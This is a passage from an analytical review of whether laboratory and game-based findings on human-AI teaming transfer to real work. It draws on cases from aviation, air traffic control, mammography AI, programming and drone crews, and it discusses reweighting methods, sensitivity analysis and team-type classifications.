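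This evidence is strong in one respect, because the outcome was performance in an aircraft. Gopher and colleagues had also analysed the skills that flying requires and argued beforehand that the game exercised some of them, especially the control of attention. The game looks little like a cockpit, so the result supports the idea that psychological fidelity can matter more than appearance.

The reason for the improvement is less certain. The comparison group had no game experience, so the test flights can't separate the benefit of practising attention from the benefit of any ten extra hours of demanding practice. Cadets who received special training may also have become more confident. Boot notes that critics have raised similar problems, including placebo effects, about research on game training in general.

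Later laboratory work with Space Fortress has also been less encouraging. Lee and colleagues (2012) put their main finding in their title, *Performance gains from directed training do not transfer to untrained tasks*. *Parietal plasticity after training with a complex video game* reports improvements on an untrained memory task, but they varied from person to person. Neither result directly contradicts the test flights, because flying may resemble the game more than a laboratory memory task does. But both results make it harder to believe that the game gave cadets a general ability to manage attention, which should have helped with other demanding tasks too.

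The case also concerns training people rather than comparing AI partners. A cadet who learns something in the game can use it in the aircraft. But to apply outside the game, a finding that people work better with one AI chef than another has to hold for different people, doing a different job, with an AI that probably shares little with either chef.

### False alarms in air traffic control

Laboratory studies suggested that people who hear many false alarms respond more slowly to real ones or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) separates two ways in which people depend on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, and missed dangers should reduce reliance. Wickens and Colcombe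 wrote that earlier data tended to support both predictions. An earlier laboratory study, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), examined whether false alarms do more harm than misses.

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) then looked for the cry-wolf effect among working air traffic controllers. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may soon come too close together. The researchers examined radar records around 497 such alerts at five facilities. From the aircraft's tracks, they worked out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course in response, how long that took and whether the aircraft came too close.

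Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Yet facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true alerts, or more aircraft coming too close to each other. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

That last detail suggests that the laboratory prediction failed because controllers watch the traffic themselves, so the alert is rarely their only sign of trouble. A series of laboratory experiments supports this explanation. When half or more of the alarms were false, most participants ignored a significant number of them, but far fewer did so once they could check whether an alarm was valid. A forecast of controllers' behaviour based on an experiment without such checks would therefore have been wrong.

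The field study can't rule out a cry-wolf effect. It compared facilities as they were, and a facility with more false alerts might also have had more experienced controllers. It also covered only five facilities. If each counts as one data point, the correlation between false alerts and poor responses would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

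Counting unanswered alerts doesn't settle the question either. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers made no response to most alerts, but many of those alerts were very brief. A controller may ignore such an alert because the danger has already passed or an earlier instruction is about to resolve it.

The share of false alerts can also be much higher than at these five facilities. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace as false. Controllers who cope well when about half their alerts are false may not do so when nearly all are.

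These alert systems are conventional automation, and a controller doesn't share a plan with them as a person might with an AI teammate. The case is still relevant to teaming games, where a player may have no other way to check what a partner is about to do.

### Mammography before modern AI

Breast screening is the best-documented case of human-machine work moving from the laboratory into practice. Radiologists look for cancer in X-ray images called mammograms. In a reader study, the field's version of a laboratory experiment, they interpret stored mammograms from patients whom the researchers already know did or did not have cancer.

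From the late 1990s, clinics could buy computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to reconsider. The early evidence looked promising. *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (Warren Burhenne et al., 2000) reviewed earlier mammograms of women later found to have cancer. The software marked 77% of the cancers that a panel of radiologists thought should have been followed up.

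Results from clinical practice did not confirm this. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered about 429,000 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which introduced the software. At those seven, specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear increase in cancers found. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covered about 626,000 later mammograms and also found no benefit. Sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it.

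Part of the explanation is that radiologists may not act on a mark even when the software has correctly marked a cancer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software marks 90% of mammograms with cancer and 30% of those without. In a reader study with 50 cancers among 100 women, it marks 45 women with cancer and 15 without, so 75% of the marked women have the disease. In a screening programme with five cancers per 1,000 women, it marks four or five women with cancer and about 299 without, so only about 1.5% of the marked women have the disease. Radiologists therefore have good reason to take the marks seriously in the reader study and to dismiss nearly all of them in screening, even though the software is equally accurate in both settings.

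Something similar could happen with an AI teammate. A game designer studying how people handle an AI's mistakes will usually make those mistakes frequent, because otherwise the experiment would take too long. People who supervise a system that rarely fails may behave quite differently.

### Mammography with modern AI

Newer AI has done better. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,915 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sorted the mammograms by risk and gave the radiologists decision support. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk.

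*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear between a clear screening and the next one. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
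|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that interval cancers did not become appreciably more common with AI. It did not show that they became rarer, because the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which includes 1.

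The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. The rates in the table imply about 340 detected cancers with AI support and 265 without it, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel took the more favourable view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

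Small studies can miss differences in rare outcomes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the trial's interim result for the first 80,033 women. Cancer detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Because cancer is rare in screening, a trial needs far more people than a game in which every round yields a score. A game about rare failures would also need a large sample.

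Results from ordinary practice are in the same direction as the trial's. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed about 463,000 women in Germany and found a detection rate nearly 18% higher when radiologists used AI. The radiologists chose when to use it, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

How much a screening programme gains from AI may still depend on where it is. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, summarised how well AI performs without a radiologist, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation of cancers from healthy tissue). The average was about 0.89, but the predicted range for a new study was 0.73 to 0.96. The review therefore recommends that each programme test the AI on its own patients before relying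 on it. It also notes that the randomised evidence of higher detection came from one country and one AI system.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions presented as an AI's. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists classified only about 46% of the images correctly, compared with 82% when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. This result and MASAI's can both be right, because the experiment measured what happens when the AI is wrong, while MASAI measured the net result of using an AI that is usually right within a carefully designed procedure. A screening programme can benefit from AI overall and still miss some cancers because radiologists follow its wrong suggestions.

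The older software's disappointing results were a poor guide to how the newer AI would perform, because the two differed in accuracy and in how they divided the work with radiologists. The older software gave every radiologist marks to review, whereas the AI in MASAI also determined how many radiologists should read each image. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI was an independent third reader whose results the radiologists couldn't see. A laboratory test of a person working with an AI therefore reveals little about a workplace that will combine them differently.

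### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of laboratory evidence on this question. It combines 370 effects from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

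The average combines cases with different results. When people were better than the AI at the task, combining the two tended to outperform either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower performance. Combinations also did relatively worse at making decisions than at creating content, although few experiments involved creative work. All the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly predate today's general-purpose AI agents.

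Field experiments have so far tested mainly the comparison with people alone. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues worked with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned them to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without a generative AI. The problems came from the employees' own business units. Compared with people working alone without AI, the quality of the ideas rose by:

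- 0.24 standard deviations for pairs without AI
- 0.37 for individuals with AI
- 0.39 for pairs with AI

An individual with AI did at least as well as two colleagues without it, and adding a second person made almost no difference once AI was available. This agrees with laboratory evidence that AI helps people on average. The gain was smaller than the laboratory average, but the tasks are too different to attribute that to the setting. The experiment had no condition in which the AI developed ideas alone, so it can't show whether the professionals improved on what the AI would have produced without them. In the laboratory, people working with AI compared poorly with AI alone. The experiment also lasted only a day, and the AI answered requests but took no actions of its own.

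*Collaborating with AI Agents* comes closer to testing teammates. More than 2,200 people made advertisements for a think tank in an online workspace where they and a partner, human or AI, could both edit the text and images. The researchers then ran the ads on a social media platform, which displayed them about five million times. In online ratings, human-AI teams had produced better text and human pairs better images. Ads with higher-rated text or images tended to get more clicks, so the ratings predicted how ads performed outside the experiment. Overall, the two kinds of team did about equally well. But the field test covered only the ads, and the teamwork itself took place among recruited participants in a purpose-built workspace.

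In two studies of programming, AI sped up work on a small test task but slowed work on real projects. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a small web server from scratch, and those with an AI assistant finished in 56% less time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 real tasks in large software projects they already knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them about 20% of their time.

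The later study used more capable AI, so better technology can't explain the reversal. More likely reasons are that the developers had little to gain from help with code they knew, and that real projects have standards a small test program doesn't. AI agents have since improved greatly, so neither figure describes programming now. When METR tried to update the study, many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, a problem that a game avoids. As a result, the developers who took part and the tasks they submitted were less representative.

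### Teaming in real aircraft

Direct comparisons between results from inside and outside the laboratory are scarcest in research on human-AI teaming. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, which found that most took place in laboratories.

Military aviation has taken some AI agents from simulation to real flight, mainly through DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. In 2020, an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in simulated dogfights, with the advantage of exact information about its opponent's position. By 2023, AI agents were flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close-range engagements against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. The skill carried over to a real jet, but only after engineers had revised the software extensively between flights. These tests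 assessed whether an AI could fly and fight safely, so they don't show how well a person and an AI work together.

The same programme also used a small jet trainer to study pilots' trust in AI. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands by hand, while sensors recorded the reactions of a second pilot, who experienced the flight as if the AI were in control. This resembles the Wizard of Oz method, except that an AI made the decisions and a person only moved the controls. The setup could show whether pilots react differently to an AI when the aircraft is real, but a firm answer would require the same pilots to fly the same manoeuvres in a simulator.

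A less ambitious system has seen much more use. Since 2014, many F-16s have carried software that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. Its designers made it act only at the last moment because pilots would probably switch off a system that interfered with normal flying. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed F-16 pilots about their trust in it. The software is a safety device rather than a teammate, since it does only one thing and doesn't negotiate with the pilot. But it gave researchers a rare chance to ask people about an automated system that might save their lives.

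### Direction, size and ranking

The direction of the effects has been the most durable part of these findings. Most laboratory effects in psychology keep their sign in the field, game training helped real cadets, and modern AI helped radiologists find cancer in practice as well as in tests on stored images. In the exceptions, the workplace changed how much people needed the machine's help or how often that help was worth having. Controllers could see the traffic for themselves, radiologists using the older software saw far fewer cancers than in a reader study, and METR's developers already knew their code. A change in surroundings alone would probably have mattered less.

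The size of effects has carried over much less reliably. The work-related effects in *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* were a little over half as large in the field as in the laboratory. Mitchell's averages are more favourable, but the results behind them vary widely between topics. A 20% higher score with a new AI in a cooking study is therefore no reason to expect a 20% improvement elsewhere.

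Teaming games usually compare several AI partners and name the best, so ranking is the question they address most often. There is almost no field evidence on whether those rankings hold outside the games. In the field studies, radiologists, controllers and product developers worked with or without one system, and the studies seldom compared two designs of the same system. The available evidence comes from the games themselves, where replacing human proxies with real people has been enough to change the ranking of AI partners.

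The cases probably also give too favourable a picture. Hospitals and air forces seldom pay for a field trial of something that failed in the laboratory, so the comparison leaves out most interventions that work only in the field and many that work nowhere.

The closest thing to a matched test for teaming games is still the drone trials that followed the lunar-lander work, and those took place indoors. No published study appears to have compared the same set of AI partners first in a cooking game and then in a job where people depend on them. The obstacle is partly practical, because an AI trained to carry onions in a game can't do a job outside it. Researchers could instead test a design feature, such as whether the AI waits for its partner to commit to a task before choosing its own, in both the game and a warehouse.

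## How can one reason from a result in a game to a deployment?

Until researchers run matched tests of that kind, anyone choosing an AI for real work has to reason from the game to the workplace. A list of limitations, such as student players and short rounds, gives a buyer little help with this. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They want researchers to state the assumptions that, if true, would justify applying a result elsewhere. A fire service could then check those assumptions one by one.

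### Four kinds of difference

Campbell and Stanley asked in 1963 which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalises to, a question that Pearl and Bareinboim cite. The table applies this question to a cooking experiment and an invented deployment.

| | Cooking game | Fire service |
|---|---|---|
| People | Online volunteers, mostly beginners | Trained firefighters |
| Treatment | An AI chef that moves on its own | An AI that suggests rooms on a screen |
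| Outcome | Soups delivered in a few minutes | People found and injuries avoided over years |
| Context | A small bonus and no danger | Lives at stake and a chain of command |

The "treatment" is whatever the experimenter varies, here the AI and its interface. It may soon change, because developers keep updating their systems. *Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) treats time as part of external validity and argues that rapid change in what researchers study can be a large source of error.

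Statistical methods can adjust for differences between people and, to a limited extent, between contexts. They can't establish that a result about one AI applies to another, or convert the number of soups made in a game into the number of people rescued in a deployment. Researchers have to narrow those gaps when they design the experiment, for example by using the interface that crews will have and measuring missed rooms as well as speed.

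### Size or direction?

A forecast can predict the size of an effect or only its direction. A fire service usually needs to know the size, because an AI that helps only slightly may not be worth its price.

The direction of an AI's effect is easier to forecast than its size. A researcher can test the AI in some conditions that seem more favourable than the workplace and others that seem less favourable. If the AI helps in all of them, and its effect at work falls within the range of those results, then it helps at work too. But the games can't confirm that the effect will fall within that range, since a real fire may be harder on a human-AI team than the hardest kitchen in a cooking game.

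### Reweighting a result for different people

To forecast the size of an effect, Pearl and Bareinboim begin with a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers in the example are older on average. If the treatment works the same way at any given age in both cities, a researcher can keep the Los Angeles results for each age group and weight them by New York's ages:

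*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P*\*(*z*)

Here *y* is the outcome, *z* is the age group, and the sum runs over all age groups. The term do(*x*) means that the experimenter assigned treatment *x*, so people didn't choose it themselves. *P* stands for probabilities in Los Angeles, and *P*\* for those in New York. For average gains, this transport formula becomes:

expected gain = Σ (gain within a group) × (group's share in the new setting)

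Suppose that an AI's assistance adds 40 points to a novice's score and 2 points to an expert's. (These numbers are invented.) In a sample with 90% novices, the average gain is

0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 2 = 36.2

In a workforce with 10% novices, it should be

0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8

The gain shrinks by 84% even though novices and experts each respond as they did before. It stays positive because both groups benefit, so any mixture of them does too. If the AI instead lowered experts' scores by 5 points, the sample would still show a gain of 35.5 points, but the workforce would lose half a point. The fast *Minecraft* builders slowed down when their helper explained itself, which suggests that such a reversal is possible.

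The 5.8 points are also only a forecast of what the workforce would gain in the game. Treating them as a forecast for the job assumes that the AI helps novices at work as much as it helps novices in the game, and that the same is true for experts.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the sample has 90 novices and 10 experts, and gains within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the sample's average gain is about 2 points. The standard error of the workforce estimate is about 5.7 points, nearly as large as the forecast, because the ten experts receive nine-tenths of the weight. Testing 50 novices and 50 experts would reduce that standard error to about 2.6 points.

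The same thing happens with real data. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, reweights an experiment with cash grants for young adults in northern Uganda. The grants increased vocational training by 337 hours among the participants. When the participants were weighted to resemble the region's population in traits such as age, gender and education, the estimate fell to 207 hours, and its standard error rose from 16 to 68. The estimated effect on earnings fell by about half and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

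### Choosing the groups

The formula works only with suitable groups. In a second example, Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which indicates people's age but doesn't itself change how they respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, people with equal skill in the two cities differ in age, so the treatment affects them differently.

Experience with video games could mislead a teaming researcher in the same way. Suppose it matters only as a clue to skill at the task. Half of the volunteers seldom play, and all of those are novices, so they gain 40 points. Of the other half, 80% are novices, and the average gain is 32.4. In the workforce, 80% seldom play, but most of them are experts at the job. Weighting by gaming experience gives

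0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 32.4 ≈ 38.5

The correct figure is still 5.8, so this adjustment is worse than making no adjustment. A researcher would do better to measure skill at the task directly.

Traits that the AI can change cause another problem. For example, the AI may affect performance partly by changing how much players trust it. If so, a researcher can't just group players by their trust at the end of the session and weight the groups by trust among workers. Pearl and Bareinboim show that such cases need a different formula, which uses how the trait responds to the treatment in the new setting.

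### When nobody tested the experts

If all the volunteers are novices, the experiment shows a gain of 40 points, but the formula also needs the gain for experts, which the experiment did not measure. Huang calls this an overlap violation, because some people in the new setting had no chance of being in the experiment. Adjusting the results later or collecting more information about the volunteers cannot fix it.

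The size of the error depends on how many people are missing and how differently they respond. In the example, assuming that everyone responds like a novice overstates the gain by

0.9 × (40 − 2) = 34.2 points

If experts made up only a tenth of the workforce, the error would be 3.8 points.

A researcher who can't test experts can still calculate how large a loss among them would overturn the conclusion. If novices make up 10% of the workforce and gain 40 points each, a loss of about 4.4 points per expert would cancel the overall gain. A fire service that considers such a loss plausible has good reason to test experts before it buys. The researcher can instead limit the claim to people like those in the study.

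The groups missing from a sample aren't always obvious. The Ugandan experiment included only people who had applied for a grant and passed a screening, so Huang warns that even the reweighted estimates may be wrong for people with less initiative or fewer connections. Similarly, online volunteers choose to play with an AI, whereas an employer may require its staff to use one. Also, if the players who find an AI most frustrating drop out, the final sample contains nobody like them, even though the workforce does.

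### When the setting changes the effect

Even if the players match the workers perfectly, the contexts still differ. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, examined how far personal traits explain why results vary between places. They used 680 studies at 65 sites, drawn from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, they used one site's result to predict a range for the other's. The ranges missed the other site's actual result too often, even after adjustment for traits such as age, gender, education and political views. The paper also cites research on welfare-to-work programmes in which such traits explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

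Jin and colleagues found that the unexplained differences were often smaller than the measured ones when they put both on a common scale. A researcher could therefore use the measured differences to judge how much to widen a forecast's range. But the laboratories were all trying to run the same experiment. Jin and colleagues warn against applying the pattern where recruitment changes, for example from students to middle-aged people, and moving from a cooking game to fighting a real fire is a much larger change.

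Differences in stakes between a game and a deployment are particularly hard to account for because stakes are usually the same for everyone in an experiment. If every player competes for the same small bonus, recruiting another thousand players won't show how danger would change the AI's effect. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) study this problem in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*. They use a taxonomy by Egami and Hartman that separates differences between people from differences between contexts, and they treat the effect in a new context as a starting value plus a contribution from each feature of that context.

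The following numbers adapt one of their examples. An AI adds 6 points in a calm game with nothing at stake, and 18 points in a simulator with high stakes and time pressure. Together, stakes and time pressure account for the additional 12 points, but these two experiments can't show how much each contributes. The gain in a workplace with high stakes and little time pressure is therefore

6 + (contribution of stakes)

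This could be almost any number. If the researcher assumes that neither feature changes the gain by more than 10 points in either direction, stakes must contribute between 2 and 10 points, and the forecast is a gain of between 8 and 16. Lowering the limit to 7 points narrows the forecast to between 11 and 13. A limit of 5 is impossible, because two contributions of at most 5 can't add up to 12.

Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range, so that readers can see how much of the forecast comes from data and how much from judgement. The calculation assumes that the two contributions can be added together, which would be wrong if, for example, high stakes made people check the AI only when they had time. The researcher can include a term for that interaction, but this adds another unknown.

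The number of unknowns grows quickly. Boyarsky and colleagues used experiments from six other countries to make a forecast about small loans in Bosnia. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, but they had nine terms describing how lending conditions might matter. A single cooking experiment allows no comparisons between settings. In the example, a third experiment with high stakes and no time pressure would answer the question better than adding any number of players to the first two.

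### Are the teams of the same kind?

All these calculations assume that the game and the deployment involve the same kind of teamwork. Hughes and Habli examined how far this holds in research on human-AI teams. They searched three databases for papers published before April 2025 with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. After screening, they kept 53 papers, which described 54 experimental studies.

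One of the two researchers then coded every study with a scheme that psychologists had developed in 2012 for all-human teams. Four characteristics determined a study's team type:

- **Interdependence** is pooled if members contribute separately, sequential if one acts before another, reciprocal if two members go back and forth, and intensive if everyone works together at once.
- **Roles** are functional if members can't do each other's jobs, and divisional if they can.
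- **Leadership** may come from an outside manager, stay with one designated member, rotate, or be distributed among several members at once.
- **Communication** may pass through a central member (hub-and-wheel), follow a hierarchy (chain), or flow freely (star).

The scheme also covers physical distance and the team's life span, but Hughes and Habli left both out of the grouping because they were hard to apply to software. They judged life span by how long the team would last if the task were real, so a study labelled "long term" may have lasted only minutes.

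The four characteristics allow 96 combinations, of which the 54 studies used 15. Five combinations had at least three studies each:

| Team type | Studies | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Communication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | Sequential | Functional | Designated | Chain | A person adjusts an AI's estimate of a house price |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Intensive | Functional | Distributed | Star | A pilot, a photographer and an AI navigator take reconnaissance photographs |
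| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | Reciprocal | Functional | Designated | Chain | A person and an AI-controlled drone search for hostages |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | Reciprocal | Divisional | Distributed | Star | A person and an AI score goals in a car-football game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Intensive | Divisional | Distributed | Star | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

The ad hoc dependency and group equanimity teams have at least three members, and the other types of team are pairs. "Equanimity" is the paper's term for teammates who share a role. No study had pooled interdependence or an outside manager, although many real teams have a manager. The AI advised in 32 studies and managed in two, while people managed in 20 and advised in four.

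Hughes and Habli argue that a finding about one type of team is unlikely to apply to another that works very differently. An AI assistant and a paired equanimity team are both human-AI teams with one person and one AI, yet they differ in all four characteristics. Advice on sharing leadership from the car-football game is of little use where a person always makes the final decision. Reviews that combine studies of both types can hide such differences.

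The argument is most convincing when a finding concerns a characteristic that the other team lacks, as in that example. It is weaker for other findings, such as one about how people read an AI's explanations. That finding might well apply to both an AI assistant and a forced dependency team, since they differ only in whether the members act in sequence or go back and forth.

Hughes and Habli classified teams but did not measure whether results transfer between them. Results may not transfer even between teams of the same type. The older mammography software and the AI in the Swedish screening trial would probably both count as AI assistants, since radiologists made the final decisions, but their results were very different. To test the argument, researchers could make the same change, such as having the AI announce its next action, in two types of team and compare the effects.

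### Placing the cook and the pilot

Hughes and Habli coded both Overcooked studies in their sample as ad hoc forced dependency teams. In one of these studies, each player could do only part of the cooking, and the person directed the AI. They coded a moon-landing study as paired equanimity because the person and the AI could both control the craft's speed and rotation.

These labels apply to the experiments, not to the games themselves. In the Cramped Room kitchen, either chef can do every job and neither gives orders, so the pair is closer to paired equanimity. In the lander experiment by Reddy and colleagues, only the pilot knew the landing site and the copilot was better at flying, so that pair is closer to forced dependency. Someone planning a deployment therefore needs to know much more than that a method worked in Overcooked.

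The coding involves some judgement, and only one person did it, so nobody can tell how often a second coder would have disagreed. The search also missed papers that use other terms, such as "human-agent teaming". Hughes and Habli have published their coding of each study so that readers can check it.

An earlier classification partly fills the gap left by the search terms. *Developing a Team Classification Scheme for Human-Agent Teaming* (Chung, Holder and colleagues, 2024) applied nine dimensions to 25 testbeds used in 68 studies. Its scheme is also adapted from one for human teams and shares the four characteristics above. It adds the direction and medium of communication, and differences in authority. The medium helps in comparing games because it separates a kitchen game played in silence from one where the chefs can talk.

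Chung and colleagues found that much of the research paired one person with one agent, that the person usually led, and that teams tended not to change how they worked over time. The larger review of 103 testbeds reported by Michigan Engineering found the same pattern, and only two of its cases allowed either the person or the agent to lead. The two reviews used different samples and units, so their counts aren't comparable. But both found little research on teams in which the leader changes, as may happen in an emergency when the commander is out of contact.

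### Using the checklist

Hughes and Habli end with a checklist of 12 questions for researchers to answer when they design or report a study. Anyone planning a deployment can answer the same questions and compare their answers with the study's. The table compares the answers for a silent pair in the Forced Coordination kitchen with those for the invented fire crew.

| Question | Cooking pair | Fire crew with a search AI |
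|---|---|---|
| How many people and AIs? | One of each | Six people and one AI |
| What is the intended application? | Often none beyond the game | Firefighting |
| What is the team's goal? | Deliver soups | Find everyone in the building |
| What do the people do? | Half of the cooking | Command, search and rescue |
| What does the AI do? | The other half | Suggest the next room |
| How do they interact? | By passing items over a counter | Through suggestions on a screen |
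| What is the interdependence? | Reciprocal | Sequential between the AI and the commander |
| What is the role structure? | Functional | Functional |
| Who leads? | Both chefs | The commander |
| How does communication flow? | Freely, but only through actions | Down a chain of command |
| Does physical distance matter? | No | Yes |
| How long does the team last? | One session | Years |

The two teams match only in their role structure. The AI looks more like an assistant to the crew, so a study in which people accept or reject an AI's advice would be a better starting point than this kitchen game, even if the study's task had nothing to do with fire.

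The checklist has no questions about the people's skill, the stakes, how often the AI is wrong, or how researchers measured success. A study of AI advice could match the crew on every question and still overstate the benefit if its players were novices and its AI never made a mistake.

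## How have researchers built tasks that are closer to real work?

When a game differs from a job in almost every respect, as the silent kitchen differs from the fire crew, researchers can look for a closer match instead of adjusting the results afterwards. Some study the job and design a new task based on it. Others adopt a richer commercial game, move toward the workplace in stages, or repeat an experiment in several tasks. Each approach has a drawback, usually less experimental control or fewer participants.

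### Starting from the job

Designers base a synthetic task on a real job. They begin with a cognitive task analysis, which examines what the people doing the job have to notice, remember, decide and tell each other. They then keep only the demands they want to study. In the late 1990s, researchers analysed the work of reconnaissance drone operators in this way, including those who flew the US Air Force's Predator.

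This tradition includes the simulator in which a pilot, a navigator and a photographer take reconnaissance photographs. *Acquiring Team-Level Command and Control Skill for UAV Operation* (Cooke, Pedersen and colleagues, 2006) describes such tasks as a middle ground between highly artificial laboratory tasks and field settings that researchers often can't control.

The simulator keeps the way a crew's knowledge is divided. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits, the pilot flies the drone, and the photographer knows which camera settings a good picture needs. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets. For each target, the crew should exchange messages in a fixed order:

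1. The navigator tells the pilot about the target.
2. The pilot and the photographer agree on an altitude and a speed.
3. The photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good.

Because the order is known, researchers can measure coordination from the timing of the messages alone. If the information arrives at time *I*, the negotiation takes place at time *N* and the feedback comes at time *F*, the coordination score is

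κ = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

Suppose these events happen at minutes 2, 4 and 6. The score is 4/2 = 2. If the navigator's information arrives only at minute 5, after the other two have negotiated, the score drops to 1/2. Any score below 1 means that the information came too late. But a crew that took twice as long over every step would still score 2, and so could a crew that agreed on the wrong altitude. The score describes the pattern of an exchange, so researchers also need to measure how well the mission went.

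Students in the simulator face none of the real job's danger, and they learn their roles in about an hour and a half. The short training makes experiments possible, but it also means the players are beginners at a job that real crews take much longer to learn.

### Preparing a crew for a synthetic pilot

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports a project to replace the pilot with a program that could fly the drone and exchange typed messages with two people. The researchers ran two experiments with human pilots before testing the program.

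The first experiment compared typing with speaking, because the laboratory's crews had always talked over an intercom and the program could handle text better than speech. Ten crews typed and ten spoke. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message. The speaking crews scored higher in every mission, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without this experiment, comparing crews with the program to the laboratory's earlier crews would have mixed up the effect of the AI with the effect of typing.

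The second experiment tested the effect of people's beliefs about a teammate. In 20 crews, a human participant flew the drone from another room. The researchers told half of the navigators and photographers that this pilot was a computer and the other half that it was a person elsewhere. Random assignment to the two groups makes this a cleaner test of belief than the spacecraft experiment with "Alice".

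The two groups had almost the same average mission score, 259 when people thought their pilot was a person and 256 when they thought it was a computer. Those who thought it was a computer rated it as a better team member and reported a lower workload by the last mission. They also made more suggestions, 696 against 511. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a wish to control the automation, but the overall difference in suggestions was not statistically significant. The research group later reported that the crews who thought they had a computer pilot handled individual targets less efficiently.

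The deception may not have worked well. When the researchers asked afterwards whether people had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90% of those in the "computer" group said yes. The researchers point out that the question itself may have prompted that answer. If many people really did suspect a human pilot, the experiment understates the effect of firmly believing that the pilot is a computer.

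### What the synthetic pilot did

The synthetic pilot was a cognitive model, a program designed to reproduce how people think as well as what they do. The US Air Force's research laboratory built it from about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It could handle misspelled messages, but people's phrasing varied too much for it, so the researchers gave its human teammates a template for their messages.

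In the main experiment, ten crews flew with the synthetic pilot, ten with another novice, and ten with an experimenter who knew the task well and followed a script to ask for information at the right moments. Each crew flew five missions, starting each with 1,000 points and losing some for alarms and for missed or slow photographs.

| Pilot | Crew's score | Pilot's own score | Efficiency at targets |
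|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 293 | 608 | 820 |
| Novice | 249 | 765 | 866 |
| Experimenter | 398 | 854 | 939 |

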